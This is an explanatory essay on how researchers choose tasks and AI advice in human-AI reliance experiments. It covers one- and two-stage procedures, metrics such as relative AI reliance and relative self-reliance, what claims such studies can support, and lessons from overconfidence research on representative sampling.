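# Choosing the items in human-AI reliance experiments, and what the results can show

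## What a reliance experiment measures

A reliance experiment is a study of how people use advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Participants work through a series of tasks, and the AI suggests an answer to each. Some of the answers are wrong, and the experimenter records which ones participants follow. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction run these experiments to find out whether people accept too much bad advice (over-reliance) or reject too much good advice (under-reliance). Often they also test whether a design change, such as adding an explanation to the advice, reduces either one. Each task, together with its AI advice, is called an item. The amount of over-reliance measured depends partly on which items the experimenter chooses.

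Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Participants read each review, marked it as genuine or fake, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction. For half of them, the screen also highlighted the words that weighed most in the prediction. Participants could then keep or change their answer, and they rated their confidence again. Each person judged 16 reviews, earned 12 cents for every right answer, and got no feedback during the task. The experimenters could score every answer because crowd workers had written the fake reviews to order.

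Experimenters score participants' behaviour. A participant may distrust the AI and follow it anyway, or trust it in general and overrule it on one review, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace the record of answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also distinguish trust from reliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They count both adopting a wrong output and handing over a decision that the person should have kept as over-reliance.

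### Answering once or twice

The hotel-review trial follows the two-stage procedure, in which people answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. The procedure comes from older research on human advisers, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. Experimenters vary the details. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants also had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to show they had read the advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants learned after each problem whether they had been right, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

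In the one-stage procedure, the advice appears together with the task and people answer once. This is quicker, but the experimenter never learns what each person would have answered alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, show how much that can matter. They had 47 trained tutors and 48 members of an online panel judge whether a tutor's praise of a pupil was effective, with a verdict from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 beside the text. On items where the verdict was wrong, the tutors erred 66% of the time and the panel members 76%. Every participant also judged some items without AI, and on items of the same kind the tutors erred 52% of the time and the panel members 54%. The wrong verdicts therefore account for about 14 and 22 percentage points, and the remaining errors reflect the difficulty of the items. Without this comparison, the 66% and 76% could be mistaken for heavy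 over-reliance.

With a no-AI condition of this sort, the one-stage procedure can show how the AI changes answers on average, but not whether it changed a particular answer. The two-stage procedure can show both, but it also changes the behaviour being studied, because someone who has just committed to a diagnosis may defend it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists in the one-stage group reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the two-stage group. The two-stage group made 10,560 diagnoses and revised only 70 of them after seeing the AI's output, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it.

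Nineteen people is a small sample, and the earlier experiments that Fogliato and colleagues review do not all agree. One found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first, while another detected no difference. Still, Schemmer and colleagues suspect the same effect in their own data and call their measurement an approximation of real behaviour. Two-stage studies probably understate somewhat how often people would follow advice that arrived with the task.

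### Eight outcomes and the rates built on them

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table below lists them with invented counts for 200 trials of a task with two possible answers. The AI is right in 160 trials and wrong in 40. The two columns of names follow the two schemes compared in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024). The older scheme classifies trials by the advice and the final answer only, while the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues also uses the first answer.

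| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Trials | Older scheme | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 118 | appropriate reliance | no name |
| right | right | wrong | 2 | under-reliance | no name |
| wrong | right | right | 18 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 22 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 14 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
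| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 2 | appropriate reliance | no name |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 18 | over-reliance | no name |

Four rates follow from these counts. The over-reliance rate is the share of AI-wrong items on which people follow the AI, and the under-reliance rate is the share of AI-right items on which they do not. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the other two, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). RAIR is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. RSR is the rate at which people stay right when their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

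| Measure | Computation | Result | Trials left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | (6 + 18) / 40 | 60% | the 160 with right advice |
| Under-reliance rate | (2 + 22) / 160 | 15% | the 40 with wrong advice |
| RAIR | 18 / (18 + 22) | 45% | all wrong advice, and right advice after a right first answer |
| RSR | 14 / (14 + 6) | 70% | all right advice, and wrong advice after a wrong first answer |
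| Final accuracy | (118 + 18 + 14 + 2) / 200 | 76% | none |

The same group of people can have an over-reliance rate of 60% and an RSR of 70% because RSR leaves out trials in which the person was already wrong before the AI agreed with them. Such trials make up 18 of the 24 over-reliance trials, as the bottom row of the first table shows. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment, and von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, do so for the same reason. But wrong advice that confirms a wrong first answer may still do damage, for instance if it leads a hesitant doctor not to seek a second opinion, and RSR does not measure this.

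This choice also leaves less data. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed confidence only on trials where the first answer and the AI's prediction differed, which left 206 trials from 27 people. Scores for individual participants rest on even fewer trials. Casolin and colleagues gave each person 12 bird photographs to identify, and the AI was wrong on five, so a participant's RSR could rest on at most five photographs. They also noticed that pooling all trials gives some people more weight than others. Suppose one participant gets good advice on one wrong answer but keeps the answer, while another gets good advice on two wrong answers and corrects both. The pooled RAIR is two thirds, but the average of the two personal scores is one half. Casolin and colleagues preferred the average, and entered 50% for participants whose fraction was zero divided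 by zero, which pulls the group average towards 50%.

The term "over-reliance" has no settled definition. Schemmer and colleagues use it only when a person gives up a right answer for a wrong one. In the invented data, that happened in 6 of the 20 trials where it could have, or 30%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) give a formula that divides the same 6 trials by all 60 in which the first answer and the advice differed, which gives 10%. The same set of answers can therefore yield an over-reliance figure of 60%, 30% or 10%, and two published percentages are comparable only if their denominators match.

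Some common measures of reliance don't depend on whether answers are correct, so they can't separate good reliance from bad. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's (here 160 of 200, or 80%), and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer (24 of 60, or 40%). The paper also defines accuracy on the trials that began in disagreement, which here is 32 of 60, or 53%.

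The tables assume that each question has two possible answers. When there are more, as in naming a bird species, a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can all be wrong and all different. The experimenter then has to record whether people took the AI's answer, because a wrong final answer no longer proves that they did.

### Rates for one kind of item, and scores that mix both

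All four rates are conditional, each describing behaviour either on items where the AI was right or on items where it was wrong. Final accuracy combines both kinds of item in whatever proportion the experimenter has set. In the invented data, people ended up right on 85% of the 160 items where the AI was right and 40% of the 40 where it was wrong, which gives a final accuracy of 76%. With equal numbers of each kind, the same behaviour would have given 62.5%.

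In the hotel-review study, the AI was a text classifier that was right on 86% of reviews. To get enough wrong advice, Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews participants saw so that the AI was right on only half of them. Without highlighted words, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. With them, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR fell to 69%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Participants' final accuracy was 54% without the highlighting and 56% with it. These accuracies were measured with an AI that was wrong half the time, so they should not be expected when the classifier is in ordinary use, where the same reliance habits would also cause a different amount of total harm.

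*Appropriate reliance*, meaning following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, is often reported as one number, which can mislead even when the proportion of errors is realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised that number by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

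Conditional rates control for the proportion of AI errors, but they still depend on which items the experimenter chooses. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. An experimenter can therefore expect more switching with items that leave people unsure than with items on which they feel certain, even if the AI is equally accurate on both.

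### Where the items and the advice come from

Experimenters can select items for a property such as difficulty or wrong AI advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did. Adversarial items are selected to make the AI fail or to make users follow advice they should reject. In the hotel-review task, for example, an experimenter could reword a genuine review until the classifier labelled it fake, and then show participants that label.

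Random items are drawn by chance from a defined pool. Chen and colleagues came close to this by giving each participant a different draw from about 200 responses collected by a tutor-training system. However, they fixed GPT-4's accuracy at 80%, or four errors in every 20 items, although it had judged 88% of the pool correctly. They also made sure that the first five pieces of advice were correct. The 80% quota meant that participants saw errors more often than they typically would have with purely random selection.

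Naturalistic items are those that users bring to the AI, in their work or their own questions. The dog X-rays in the study by Fogliato and colleagues came from past patients of the company that employed the radiologists, and the AI was a model that the company was considering for use. But the researchers deliberately oversampled images on which earlier readers had disagreed, to make the task harder and any effect easier to detect. A study that uses real cases may therefore still have a hard sample of them.

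Real cases are also hard to score. For the X-rays, a finding counted as right if at least half of 10 to 13 earlier readers had reported it, and those readers agreed only weakly. Every rate depends on sorting items into AI-right and AI-wrong, and that sorting is doubtful if the label is. Scoring is harder still with chatbots because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, their answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

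The advice in an experiment can be simulated or come from a real model. To simulate it, the experimenter writes the AI's answers or decides in advance which will be wrong, and participants believe or imagine that a system produced them. This gives the experimenter full control over how many errors occur and what they look like. A real model's errors may fall on the items that people also find hard, and their wording and confidence come from the model. Real advice can also be given about invented items. Von Felten and colleagues, for example, showed 46 people the predictions of trained models about invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever.

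### What published studies use

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018, sifted 729 results, and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Their counts give a picture of common practice:

| Feature | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
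| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Two-stage procedure | 20 |
| One-stage procedure | 4 |
| Simulated AI | 7 |
| Novices as participants | 20 |

Those rows add up to 24 because two studies used both procedures. The counts describe the more careful part of the field, because Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even among these studies, fewer report under-reliance than over-reliance. In a study that tracks only over-reliance, people who reject all advice would count as a success.

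That 20 studies used novices matters to anyone who wants to apply the results at work. Most participants were crowd workers, and Raees and Papangelis found that nearly half of the studies set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. They also caution that a simulated AI may not behave like a real one or draw the same responses from people. Their review records the datasets and types of AI the studies used, but has no category for how experimenters picked items from those datasets.

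## Deciding what claim the experiment must support

How much the choice of items matters depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. An experiment with ten puzzles picked because they are hard can provide good evidence that AI advice misleads people, but almost none about how often it does. Four kinds of conclusion are common in this field, and each has different requirements for the items.

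| Claim | Items that suffice | Items that do not |
|---|---|---|
| People can be misled by such advice | A few items with wrong advice, however chosen, with unaided answers to the same questions | Wrong-advice items without unaided answers |
| Interface A reduces over-reliance more than interface B | The same wrong-advice items under both interfaces, covering every kind of error the claim covers | Items with one kind of error, if the claim is about errors in general |
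| People reason badly about AI advice | Any items, if participants know enough to work out the best decision | Items with an error rate that participants could not have known |
| This system causes a given amount of harm in use | Items drawn from its actual use, or a sample that departs from it in known ways | Items whose relation to actual use is unknown |

### Whether people can be misled

To show that something can happen, an experimenter needs only clear cases of it. Adversarial items are fine for this, because the claim isn't about frequency. Random items can even be a poor choice. If an AI is right 95% of the time and each participant sees 20 random items, about 36% of participants will see no wrong advice.

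The experimenter does need unaided answers, as in the study of tutors, to show that the advice misled people. In the second study of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, university students solved ten visual puzzles, each with eight possible answers. The researchers chose hard puzzles, including some that most participants in their first study had got wrong, and arranged the set so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the AI was wrong, this group found the right answer only 16% of the time. But students who worked without AI solved only 25% of their puzzles, so wrong advice may have lowered the group's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The true drop was larger if the four puzzles the AI got wrong were easier for people than the other six, and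 smaller if they were harder.

### Whether one interface works better than another

If an experimenter randomly assigns people to two interfaces and shows both groups the same items with the same advice, any difference in over-reliance beyond chance comes from the interface. Selecting the items is acceptable here and often preferable, because an interface can't improve people's answers if they can already solve every item alone.

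The result still depends on the items if an interface helps with some errors and not with others. Suppose explanations expose some AI errors, because the reasoning contains an obvious slip, but make others harder to notice, because the prose is fluent. With explanations, people follow 20% of the exposed errors and 70% of the hidden ones. Without explanations, they follow 50% of each kind. If half of the errors in the study are the exposed kind, over-reliance is 45% with explanations and 50% without, so explanations look helpful. If only a fifth are, over-reliance with explanations is 60%, so they look harmful. Explanations reduce over-reliance only when the exposed kind makes up more than 40% of the errors.

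In general, let *w*ₖ be the share of the study's errors that are of kind *k*, and *d*ₖ the difference in over-reliance between the interfaces on that kind. The measured difference is then

*D* = Σ *w*ₖ *d*ₖ

and the experimenter sets the weights *w*ₖ by choosing the items. If *d*ₖ has the same sign for every kind of error, one interface wins whatever the mix, although the size of its advantage still varies. An experimenter who only wants to know which interface is better can therefore do without a representative sample, as long as the study covers the main kinds of error and reports each one separately.

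The two tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gave different rankings of the types of AI support. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, explanations from a language model raised the share of AI errors that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, and final accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. On the visual puzzles, the group with such explanations corrected the fewest errors, and the group that saw the AI's probability for each option corrected the most, at 37.5%. The differences on the puzzles fell just short of statistical significance. Verbal explanations may suit verbal problems better, but the two tasks also used different AI models, so the results don't show why the rankings differed.

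Another weakness of the comparison on the puzzles is that the two groups may have seen different wrong answers, because the explanations came with Claude's answers and the probabilities with those of DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles. And in each task, all the evidence about how people handle AI errors comes from just four errors. The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought this kind of dependence on particular situations was so serious that experimenters must sample situations as they sample people.

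### Whether people reason badly

Calling people biased or careless for following wrong advice implies that they should have known better. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that an experiment can support this charge only if participants had enough information to identify the best decision. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well, even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a participant can follow wrong advice without making a mistake in judgment.

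The argument rests on statistical decision theory. There is an uncertain state θ, such as whether a hotel review is fake. The participant sees a signal *v*, here the review and the AI's verdict, and chooses an action *a*. A scoring rule *S*(*a*, θ) fixes the reward for each action in each state, and a joint distribution π(*v*, θ) gives the probability of each signal occurring together with each state. After seeing *v*, an ideal participant believes in state θ with probability

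*q*(θ) = π(*v*, θ) / Σ π(*v*, θ′)

where the sum runs over all possible states, and then picks the action with the highest expected score, Σ *q*(θ) *S*(*a*, θ). Even a perfect reasoner can't do this without some knowledge of π and *S*. The experimenter can supply that knowledge in several ways, for instance with a set of solved examples or with a probability that already answers the question.

When participants have this information, Hullman and colleagues can trace a poor score to a limited set of causes. People may start from the wrong beliefs, misread the display, update their beliefs badly, make bad choices given their beliefs, or misunderstand the task. Without it, each participant has to guess what the experimenter left out, and a poor score may reflect a reasonable guess that differed from the experimenter's assumptions.

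By this standard, most studies have overreached. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. All 39 to which their framework applied drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Even information that would have been enough was sometimes wrong. The most common error was to tell participants the model's accuracy on test data and then show them cases on which its accuracy was different. The sample predates the spread of chatbots, so current practice may differ.

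#### Expecting a good AI and getting a bad one

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a participant is 70% sure of hers when the AI disagrees. She believes that the AI is right 90% of the time and that its errors are unrelated to her own. The probability that she is right and the AI is wrong is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Given that they disagree, the AI is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or 79%, so she should switch. But suppose the experimenter has picked items on which the AI is wrong 40% of the time. The two probabilities become 0.28 and 0.18, the AI's chance of being right falls to 39%, and she should keep her answer. If she still believes the AI is right 90% of the time, she will switch and appear over-reliant in the data, even though her only mistake was about the AI's accuracy on these items.

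Participants can misjudge an AI's accuracy even when researchers state it. In the first study of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%. That figure was a rough summary for two models that took turns as the adviser. DCNet had scored 87.9% on a large test set, while Claude had solved 10 of 16 puzzles, or 62.5%. Anyone who believed the 76% figure would have trusted Claude too much.

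Even if the figure were accurate, following wrong advice would not always be a mistake. In the study with ten puzzles, the AI got 60% of them right, and students working alone got 25%. A student who knew both numbers, but could not tell which puzzles the AI had got wrong, would do best to copy every answer. That student would score 60% and have an over-reliance rate of 100%. The groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%.

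To find a flaw in reasoning, the experimenter has to show that people ignored information they could have used to tell when the AI was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes a benchmark the experimenter can use for this, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the participants did. Suppose participants and the AI disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. In 50 of them the AI reports high confidence and is right 40 times, and in the other 50 it reports low confidence and is right 20 times. The best policy is to follow only the high-confidence advice, which gives 70 right answers. Participants who follow 80% of the advice in each group get 56. The ideal decision-maker, also made to follow 80 times, would follow all 50 high-confidence answers and 30 of the others, and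 get 64. So participants lose six answers by following too often and eight by failing to use the AI's confidence. A set of items with a different mix of high- and low-confidence advice would change both losses.

#### The reply that real users don't know the error rate

Hullman argues in a blog post, *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), that withholding the AI's error rate does not make an experiment realistic, even though people who use AI products rarely know how often those products are wrong. Outside the laboratory, people have their own goals and beliefs about the decision they face. They don't bring these to an artificial task, and there is no reason to expect the guesses they make instead to imitate real behaviour well.

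This argument is convincing for invented tasks and less so for familiar products. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year brings expectations to an experiment with it. But appealing to those expectations doesn't support the claim that users reason badly. If the chatbot is usually right, their expectations are sound, and the experimenter has replaced the product with a worse one. If it is often wrong and users had no way of finding out, they come to harm because they lack information, which doesn't show that they reason badly. A study that withholds the error rate can still describe what uninformed people do. Hullman and colleagues also accept that such a study can show, through random assignment, that an AI or an interface changed people's decisions.

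A decision researcher named Fintan raised a better objection in the comments on Hullman's earlier post, *In the real world people have goals and beliefs* (2023). Fintan had asked people for the probability that Greece would leave the European Union, that the United Kingdom would, that both would, and that at least one would. The first two numbers must add up to the same total as the last two, so Fintan could test the answers for consistency without a reward or a known outcome. Reliance experiments could use the same idea by asking participants how likely their own answer is to be right, and how likely the AI's is. Some participants may adopt the answer they consider less likely to be right. If they are paid only for being right, that choice conflicts with their own beliefs, whatever the AI's true error rate.

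### How much harm a system causes in use

An amount of harm is an average over a target population, which consists of all the uses, users and AI outputs about which the study wants to conclude. Written out, it is

*H* = Σ *P*(*u*, *i*, *o*) · *h*(*u*, *i*, *o*)

where *h* is the extra loss, compared with having no AI, when user *u* brings question *i* and receives output *o*. *P* is the share of all uses in which that combination occurs. An experiment can estimate *h* for the combinations it includes, but *P* has to come from knowledge of how people use the system. If the researcher names no population, *P* is undefined and *H* has no value, just as there is no average height until someone says whose.

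The population also needs a unit, such as questions or users. Suppose one person asks 90 questions a month and comes to harm in 2% of them, while ten others ask one question each and come to harm 20% of the time. The average harm rate is 3.8% across questions but 18.4% across users. Both are reasonable measures, and a company and a regulator might well want different ones.

Outputs belong in the formula because a model can give different answers to the same question. *New Report* (2026), a summary of AI evaluation work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table questions, a model tended to perform equally well each time it was given the same question. On the logic questions, its answers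 varied more between attempts. An experimenter who records one answer to a logic question and shows it to every participant has therefore tested only one of the outputs that users might receive.

#### From the items in the study to other items

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST publication, distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of test questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different result. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions even when we can't tell from the same data which would do better on similar ones.

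The distinction also applies to over-reliance rates. Suppose that the true rate varies across wrong-advice items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that a study uses four such items. Even with a million participants, the standard error of the average rate for items of that kind would be 20/√4, or 10 points, giving a margin of about 20 points either way. Recruiting more people makes the result more precise only for those four items. If the experimenter chose hard puzzles, an accuracy estimate can generalize only to other hard puzzles. A claim about deployment also needs an argument that users bring such puzzles to the AI.

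A single average hides this problem. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems, points out that two systems can have the same mean score but very different strengths, so the mean cannot predict how either will do when the mix of difficulty changes. It recommends measuring how success varies with difficulty. A reliance study could do this by reporting over-reliance separately for easy and hard items, which would at least let readers see how a different mix might change the average.

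#### When the item is a conversation

Chatbots make the population harder to define. In their 2025 position paper, Ibrahim and colleagues identify three features of language models that existing measures of reliance handle badly. People use the models interactively, so influence builds up over many turns and there may be no single moment at which they accept advice. The output is complex text, and a user may accept one sentence and reject the next. The models also serve so many purposes that no one standard of success fits all of them. Interactive use complicates sampling too, because a user's next question depends on the last answer. An experimenter who takes a question from a chat log and gives it to someone else therefore leaves out part of what led the user to ask it.

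Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcomes, so that a person over-relies when they rely on the model and fail to achieve the desired result. This definition suits a claim about harm, because people can be harmed whether or not they were at fault. It is a poor basis for a claim about reasoning, because it counts sensible decisions that turned out badly. It also counts people who would have failed without the model, so estimating how much harm the AI contributed still requires a comparison with people who had no AI.

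They also respond to the objection that there is little evidence of widespread over-reliance on language models. They attribute this partly to the lack of valid measures, and argue that nobody should wait for such evidence before acting. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves the size of the problem unknown. The documented cases prove that people can be misled, but a few striking cases would turn up whether the problem were common or rare.

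#### Stating how far a result reaches

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Several concern external validity, meaning how far a result holds beyond the study. Researchers should define the target population separately from the sample, name the tasks, settings and AI version that the result covers, and say where readers should not extend it. The paper's template for the main claim includes the population, task, assigned condition, effect size, comparison and study period, followed by a statement that any wider claim needs more evidence.

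Under that template, the main result of the hotel-review experiment would be roughly this: among people paid to judge 16 reviews, selected so that the AI was right on half, highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction increased relative AI reliance by about nine percentage points compared with showing the prediction alone. With that wording, few readers would mistake the result for a finding about travellers choosing a hotel.

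The guidelines are more specific about participants than about tasks. Researchers are asked to describe participants' expertise and experience with AI, justify the choice of population, and report how closely the sample matches it. None of the 33 guidelines explains how to sample the items, so researchers could follow them all and still use ten puzzles that they picked because the AI had got four wrong.

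## Whether the items must represent real use: the case from research on overconfidence

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1940s about how freely experimenters may choose their tasks. The clearest evidence comes from research on overconfidence, in which people answer quiz questions and say how sure they are of each answer. Much of the apparent overconfidence that these studies found for years turned out to come from how experimenters picked the questions. The choice of items could also partly explain high rates of over-reliance on AI.

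### Brunswik's argument about cues

Brunswik started from the fact that people often can't observe what they need to know, so they infer it from cues, visible signs that usually, but not always, go with it. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge who must predict whether a defendant will abscond on bail. The judge can find out the defendant's age, the seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant has a permanent address. None of these facts is decisive, and if one is missing, another can take its place. Brunswik used the term *ecological validity* for how well a cue predicts the outcome in the environment where people live. He assumed that people learn these validities from experience.

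If so, an experimenter who changes how well the cues predict the outcome will misdescribe the people being tested. Suppose that defendants without a permanent address abscond more often than others, and that a judge has learned to treat them as riskier. An experimenter gives her 20 old case files, chosen so that most of the defendants without a permanent address came back for trial and most of those with one fled. She will make many mistakes. Her score correctly measures how she did on those files, but it is a poor guide to how well she judges defendants in court.

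Brunswik criticised systematic design, the standard method of experimental psychology. The experimenter varies one or a few factors and holds the rest constant, or combines every level of one factor with every level of the others, equally often. This makes it easier to isolate a cause, but it also removes the correlations that exist outside the laboratory and can produce cases that never occur there. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, describes an early example of the problem. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a founder of memory research, had people memorise lists of meaningless syllables such as DAX and ZUC. The limits he measured were real, but people who retell a story rebuild it from its meaning, so the lists were a poor model of everyday memory. Hogarth thinks they misled researchers for years.

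Under representative design, the experimenter samples situations from the environment that the study is about. Brunswik did this in 1944 with one student at Berkeley. Over four weeks, an assistant accompanied her at intervals, asked her at random moments to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. The 180 estimates supported a conclusion about how well this student judged size in her daily life, but not about other people. Most experiments have the opposite weakness. Dhami and colleagues recount that Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard, because they worried about whether their participants were typical but generalised to new situations without justification.

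### Atlanta, Baltimore and the German cities

In a typical overconfidence experiment, people choose between two answers and state their confidence on a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). Overconfidence is their mean confidence minus the percentage they got right. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed an explanation based on Brunswik's ideas, in which people who don't know an answer look for a cue that separates the two options, choose the option it favours, and report the cue's validity as their confidence.

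Dhami and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know may remember that Atlanta has one of the world's 50 busiest airports and Baltimore doesn't. Among the 50 largest American cities, when only one of a pair has such an airport, that city is the larger 60% of the time. A person who has learned this will choose Atlanta and say she is 60% sure. Baltimore is larger, so she is wrong. But if the pairs are drawn at random from those 50 cities, she will be right on about 60% of the questions she answers this way, and her confidence will be accurate.

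Now suppose that the experimenter writes ten such questions and includes seven in which the city without the busy airport is larger. She gets three right, still reports 60%, and appears overconfident by 30 percentage points. If only two of the ten pairs are misleading, she gets eight right and appears underconfident by 20 points. In symbols, if *v* is the validity she has learned and *s* is the share of the study's questions on which the cue points to the right answer, then

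overconfidence = *v* − *s*

and the experimenter controls *s*. Her knowledge and her reasoning are the same in every version.

Experimenters can do this without intending to. Quiz questions are supposed to be challenging, and surprising facts make good ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that someone writing a quiz might well ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but would be unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

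To test the explanation, they gave two sets of questions to 80 students at the University of Konstanz. One set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the other, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were right 52.9% of the time with a mean confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the city pairs, they were right 71.7% of the time with a mean confidence of 70.8%, so they were not overconfident. Warning half of the students about overconfidence beforehand made no detectable difference.

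Students were still overconfident when they said they were certain about a city pair, since they were right only 90.8% of the time. They were underconfident at the bottom of the scale, so the two errors offset each other in the average. On the general-knowledge questions, only 72.4% of the answers they called certain were right.

The two sets also differed in subject matter, so Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and overconfidence returned. This rules out subject matter as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because pairs picked for being hard differ from random pairs in both respects.

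### Were the random questions only easier?

Two other psychologists, Griffin and Tversky, made this objection in 1992. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. They should therefore be less overconfident on a set they answer with 72% accuracy than on one they answer with 53% accuracy, however the experimenter chose the questions. Griffin and Tversky also reported overconfidence on questions about American states, where people were right 68% of the time about population, 51% about voting rates and 49% about education.

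*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992), a report to the research office that funded the work, summarises an alternative theory, in which people attend to how strong the evidence looks and neglect how much weight it deserves. For example, a warm letter of recommendation impresses them even if the writer isn't credible. They become overconfident when evidence is strong but deserves little weight, and underconfident when it is weak but deserves a lot. On this theory, these errors come from people's judgment, and sampling items at random wouldn't remove them.

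In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed 130 results, accumulated by 1998, on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, each result from a different group of participants. They counted a set of questions as representative only if the original researchers had defined a natural pool, such as all countries of the world, and drawn from it at random. They counted every other set as selected.

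| | Selected items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| **All sets** | 95 sets | 35 sets |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average error in confidence, ignoring direction | 10 points | 3 points |
| **Hard sets, matched for difficulty** | 29 sets | 12 sets |
| Correct answers | 65% | 65% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 5 points |

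Mean confidence was the same for both kinds of items, but accuracy differed by eight points. The cue explanation predicts this, because people use the same cues for both kinds and the cues fail more often on selected items.

The lower part of the table answers Griffin and Tversky's objection. Juslin and colleagues matched each random set on which people scored below 70% with all the selected sets that had the same score. The two groups of questions were then equally hard, but overconfidence was 10 points on the selected ones and 5 on the random ones, each with a margin of error of about two points. Difficulty can't account for this gap, so the way experimenters choose questions itself affects overconfidence.

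Matching does not explain the five points of overconfidence that people still showed on hard random questions. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, had already concluded that some overconfidence remains when the questions are representative. Juslin and colleagues suspected that much of it was a by-product of the measurement. The confidence scale starts at 50%, so people who are guessing can overstate their confidence but not understate it. Chance also contributes. If people's true accuracy and confidence are both 75%, but they happen to score 70% on one set, the set will look harder than it is and they will look overconfident by five points.

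Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 random sets from their own laboratory for both problems. Before the correction, a set that was 10 points harder showed about six points more overconfidence. Afterwards, it showed two points more, which could easily be chance. They warn that each correction depends on assumptions and that errors may add up when both are applied, so the size of the remaining bias is uncertain.

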